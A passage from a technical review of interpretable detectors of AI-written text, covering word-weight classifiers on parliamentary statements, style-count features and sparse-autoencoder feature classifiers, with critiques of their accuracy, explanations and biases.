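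On held-out paragraphs of at least 30 words, the classifier was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. Suvanto and colleagues think a neural classifier might do slightly better, but they did not train one for comparison.

To explain a verdict, they colour each word by its weight and join the word pairs with coloured arcs. The display is exact because the classifier uses only these features and a constant. But readers can't add up dozens of shades of purple and yellow by eye, and the features overlap. One AI-written sentence of 42 words had a sum of 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which the human authors prefer, lowered it to 8.8. That edit removes two words and every word pair they belong to, so the drop of 4.8 can't be attributed to one feature. After six more synonym replacements, the sum was 2.9 and the verdict was still "AI".

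The word "constructive" is weighted strongly towards AI, yet it also occurs in a human-written statement about whaling whose sum was −11.8. Suvanto and colleagues use such cases to argue against lists of telltale words. The classifier's verdict usually depends on many small weights, and a list could discourage people from using good words.

Judging a statement paragraph by paragraph raises the chance of wrongly flagging it. The classifier wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs in English. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one paragraph in 47% of human statements with ten paragraphs. Suvanto and colleagues therefore ignored paragraphs whose sums were too close to zero. With that rule, they found at least one AI paragraph in 2.4% of UK statements from 2021 and 15.5% of those from the first four months of 2026. In Sweden, the share rose from 1.0% in the 2021–22 session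 to 9.4% in 2025–26.

The figures for the earliest periods must be almost entirely false alarms, because chatbots were not yet in public use. So must most of the 3.5% in the UK in 2022, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. The rise from 2.4% to 3.5% may be due to chance, or parliamentary language may have drifted away from the training texts, though drift alone is unlikely to explain the figure of 15.5%.

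### Style counts on unfamiliar genres

Word weights worked well on one kind of text. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) gave style counts a harder test, using different kinds of text for training and testing. They rebuilt a detector from a 2023 competition, where detectors were trained on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia articles in English and Spanish and tested on news and reviews. To the original grammatical counts they added 26 features, including average sentence length, the share of punctuation marks and several measures of lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is).

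A random forest that used only these counts scored a macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.43 in English and 0.53 in Spanish. Without the 26 additions, it scored 0.41 and 0.50. These gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. The two classes were the same size, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

Among the new features, lexical diversity mattered most. One of its measures is the root type-token ratio,

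$$R=\frac{V}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *V* and *N* count distinct words and all words, as in the Uber index. According to SHAP, a higher ratio pushed the verdict towards "AI". That is surprising if one expects language models to repeat themselves. In a second task, which was to name the model that wrote a text, a higher ratio pushed towards three models from the BLOOM family and away from three from OpenAI. Lexical diversity is therefore no general mark of machine writing, because its direction depends on which model wrote the text. All six models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may differ again.

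This feature also measures less than its name suggests. A text of 100 words with 70 distinct ones has a ratio of 7.0, while a text of 400 words with 200 distinct ones has a ratio of 10.0, even though its vocabulary is more repetitive. A high value can therefore result from length alone. The classifier also performed close to chance, so its SHAP values describe how it made its predictions but may have little to do with how language models write.

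Skurla and colleagues got much better results by adding a feature from a neural network, which uses how predictable each word is to several language models to estimate the probability that the text is AI-written. Macro F1 rose to 0.89 in English and 0.87 in Spanish. Shuffling these probabilities among the texts lowered it by 0.41 and 0.34, while shuffling lexical diversity lowered it by about 0.01 at most. The main reason for a verdict is therefore that another network reached the same verdict, which is as circular as explaining a biological hazard by "hazard type: biological". The style counts are easy to understand but have almost no effect on the verdict.

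### Turning a detector into a list of described features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep the accuracy of a neural detector while naming every feature. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had examined which sparse autoencoder features accompany AI-written text, but did not measure how accurately those features were described.

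Dugan and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, to tell human texts from AI texts. They recorded its activations at four layers and used one SAE with 16,384 features for each layer. They started with public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and trained them further on texts from the task.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a description of at most 20 words for each feature, based on ten excerpts in which the feature's activity ranged from none to its strongest. To test each description, the same model received it with 50 excerpts and estimated how active the feature was in each. The simulation score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the feature's actual activity. Dugan and colleagues discarded every feature that scored below 0.7, so the classifier uses only features whose descriptions passed this test. Earlier SAE classifiers usually kept all features.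 One removed a fixed number of the worst, which doesn't guarantee that the rest are understandable.

The final step is a logistic regression on the features that passed:

$$\text{logit}=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_t h_{j,t}$$

Here *h* is the activity of feature *j* at token *t*, and *b* is a constant. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to exactly zero. Of the fine-tuned detector's features, 16,893 passed the filter, 65 of those received a nonzero weight, and about 42 were active in a typical text.

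The formula keeps only a feature's strongest activity, so a word that occurs ten times usually counts about as much as a word that occurs once. Deleting one of the ten occurrences may therefore change nothing, even if the explanation ranks the feature first.

For one peer review by GPT-4o, a stricter version with a threshold of 0.85 gave an 82% probability that the review was AI-written. The largest contributions came from variations of "innovative" (+0.27), phrases predicting influence on other researchers (+0.22) and verbs that introduce a contribution (+0.22). Seven listed features supplied 1.35 of the 2.22 points towards AI, and 15 smaller ones supplied the rest. Although each contribution is exact, the feature's description may be inaccurate. A feature described as "typos or misspellings" lowered the score by 0.10, though it was active on the first piece of the correctly spelled word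 "valuably".

### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

The main training data, from a shared task called COLING, contain about 611,000 texts from people and 39 language models. The familiar test texts come from the same pool. The unfamiliar ones include English exam essays, texts edited by a model, and passages with mixed authorship. RAID is a separate collection of eight kinds of text, from recipes to film reviews. The last column shows the share of AI texts each classifier catches when it is allowed to mislabel 5% of the human texts as AI-written.

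| Features and classifier | F1, familiar COLING | F1, unfamiliar COLING | F1, RAID | AI texts caught, unfamiliar COLING (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 930 style counts, logistic regression | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 33.6 |
| The same counts, boosted trees | 87.1 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 53.2 |
| Filtered SAE features of that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 49.1 |
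| Filtered features of the base model, public SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 61.3 |
| Filtered features of the base model, adapted SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The base model is Gemma-2-2B before fine-tuning, so it had not been trained to detect AI-written text. Its features, extracted with SAEs adapted to the texts, scored 7 points lower than the neural detector on familiar texts and 17 points higher on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning probably made the detector rely on patterns specific to the training data, while the base model kept features that apply more widely. Dugan and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that language models already learn features of AI-written text from their general training.

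The 17-point gap comes from the test set that was hardest for the neural detector. The gap was 7.4 points on another unfamiliar part of COLING and only 2.4 on RAID. Some sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, occur in both the training and the test collections, so even the unfamiliar texts are not entirely new.

Dugan and colleagues don't report a logistic regression on the base model's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found across 113 tasks that such simple baselines usually matched or beat SAE features. The gain on unfamiliar texts may therefore come from not fine-tuning the language model, and the SAE may provide names for the features without improving accuracy.

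The classifier in the last row is a new one that makes its own decisions, so its list of features can't explain why a school's neural detector flags a student's text. The classifier built from the detector's own features is closer, and it also fails on the same unfamiliar collection. But two classifiers with F1 scores of 75.2 and 75.4 can disagree about many individual texts, and Dugan and colleagues don't report how often these two gave the same label. A more direct test of what the neural detector uses would be to switch off a feature inside it and see whether its output changes.

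The filter lowered the score on unfamiliar COLING texts from 88.9 to 80.9 with the public SAEs, but left it at 92.2 with the adapted base-model features. This is likely because more of the adapted features had good descriptions. About 43,000 of them passed the filter, compared with 34,000 from the public SAEs.

The style counts have the clearest names but the lowest scores. Boosted trees, which can use combinations of features, raised F1 with style counts by 9 points on familiar texts but lowered it slightly on unfamiliar COLING texts. They made much less difference with SAE features. A list with one weight per feature therefore describes the SAE classifiers well, but it misses the information that style counts carry only in combination.

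Style counts did much better on a single kind of text. Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences, paired with reviews by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Every trained classifier had an F1 above 99 on reviews from the model whose reviews it was trained on. When the test reviews came from other models, style counts beat the fine-tuned neural detector in five of eight comparisons. After training on Llama reviews, for example, they scored 92.2 on reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the neural detector scored 80.0. The word weights for parliamentary texts also worked on a narrow genre, so a detector that handles only one kind of text may lose little accuracy by using readable features.

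### Removing a feature by rewriting the text

Nobody can cut a latent feature out of a text, so Dugan and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite the text to remove one described feature and keep everything else the same. They did this for up to 50 active features in each of 1,000 texts per dataset, half of them human-written. Then they compared the average change in the logit after rewriting with the feature's importance, which is the change in the logit when the feature is set to zero inside the classifier.

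| | COLING | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between importance and effect of rewriting | 0.36–0.62 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Features for which both changes had the same direction (%) | 60–81 | 89–99 |

The ranges cover three sets of SAE features, with and without the filter. The filter raised the correlation in all six comparisons. Among the peer-review features that passed, those with the best descriptions had the highest correlation (0.87, compared with 0.78 for those just above the threshold). This is good evidence that the simulation score selects descriptions that people can act on.

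The test checks the descriptions; the importance scores were not in doubt, since the classifier is linear. If a description is wrong, Gemini will change the wrong thing and the logit won't move as expected. However, Gemini saw keywords and a longer explanation as well as the short description, so a reader with only the short one may do worse.

A low correlation can also mean that the rewriting failed. For one punctuation feature on COLING, importance was +0.374, but the rewrites barely changed the feature's activity and moved the logit by 0.122 in the opposite direction. Removing full stops and apostrophes from a text while leaving the rest intact is almost impossible. Dugan and colleagues attribute the weaker COLING results to such features.

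Rewriting a text to change one feature also changes others. With the adapted base-model features on COLING, the targeted feature's activity changed by 37% of its usual level, and the other active features changed by 14% on average. About 100 weighted features were active in a typical text, so many small side effects could together outweigh the intended effect. Removing forms of "to be" from peer reviews moved the logit 19 times as far as the feature's importance predicted.

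Gemini may also leave traces in the text, because a text that a language model has rewritten is partly AI-written. A useful control would be to ask Gemini to remove a feature that the text doesn't contain and measure how much the logit changes.

In a separate test on whole documents, rewrites guided by the listed features usually changed more of the classifiers' predictions than general rewrites did. This suggests that the lists cover much of what the classifiers respond to.

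### Descriptions that are too broad

A feature's description can be too broad and still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello". A language model will describe the feature as "the name Tom", and this description will score perfectly even though the feature will be inactive on most Toms in other text. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a subset of descriptions by having language models turn them into search patterns. About half matched the feature's activity almost perfectly. The other half were too broad to varying degrees, so the feature could be inactive on text that fit the description.

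The way they computed the simulation score makes this fault easy to miss. The excerpts had marks around the words where the feature was most active, or around a random word if the feature was inactive. The judging model only had to decide whether the marked words fitted the description, not search the text for other places where the description would apply.

The list of top features for the fine-tuned detector shows what this can do to an explanation. All of these features had simulation scores above 0.85:

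| Description, shortened | Average push towards AI | Description of a similar feature, shortened | Average push towards human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "such as" | 0.49 | The phrase "such as" before examples | 1.23 |
| The word "article" | 0.52 | The word "article" for specific texts | 0.82 |
| Scientific research terminology | 0.27 | Scientific research vocabulary | 0.88 |

A person who reads that "such as" is evidence for both verdicts learns very little. The two features may respond to different contexts that their descriptions don't mention. They may also be active on nearly the same texts, in which case only the difference between their contributions matters, as with the log probabilities in the translation experiments. Showing their example passages side by side would help a reader distinguish these cases.

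Top features in the peer reviews include some with almost perfect descriptions, such as "the word thorough", "the word potential" and "word firstly when used as a transition". If a search pattern can reproduce such a feature, an ordinary word count could replace it, which would have an exact name and need no language model. The style counts cover function words and punctuation but not content words like "thorough", and Dugan and colleagues did not train a classifier on word counts. It is therefore unknown how much of the SAE classifiers' lead over style counts would remain if they were compared with word counts.

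### When a formatting habit is spurious

Many of the strongest features track punctuation or formatting. In the peer reviews, a feature for colons after bold headings was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for a closing bracket followed by a full stop, was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 by Llama. The human reviewers also wrote "I", "please" and "seems" more often, as a reader might have guessed.

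Kantamneni and colleagues treated such formatting signals as faults in the data. Dugan and colleagues disagree that they are always faults. A detector has to establish who wrote the text, so if a language model consistently puts colons after bold headings, whatever the subject, that pattern is evidence. A place name, by contrast, is not evidence of how translators write. Suvanto and colleagues instead removed all punctuation, though they note that keeping it helps detection slightly.

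It is better to divide features by whether they reflect the writer's habits or the way somebody prepared the data. One of the top features for Llama's reviews is an opening square bracket, like those programs put around lists. It was active in 22,541 of Llama's reviews and only 7 human ones. The bracket could be a trace of how someone saved the model's answers, and if so, it would be missing from a review that a person copied from a chat window. On COLING, one of the strongest signs of a human author is the zero in "URL_0", apparently a placeholder for a removed web address, which real essays don't contain. Saving every text in the same format and retraining the classifier would show how much accuracy depends on such traces.

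Topic can be a shortcut here too. The leading features of the base model with public SAEs include ones for software licences and web-page code, which reflect where a text came from more than who wrote it. Because each feature has a description, a developer can find and remove these one at a time, which isn't possible with a fine-tuned network.

Even a lasting habit may be a poor reason to accuse someone of using AI. The feature for "potential" was active in 92,929 reviews by GPT-4o, but also in 15,012 by people. Contractions and spelling mistakes count as signs of a human author, so careful writing that lacks them scores as less human. Suvanto and colleagues cite work suggesting that detectors are biased against second-language and neurodivergent writers. If the features are described correctly, a list of them lets these writers see which habits counted against them and contest the verdict.
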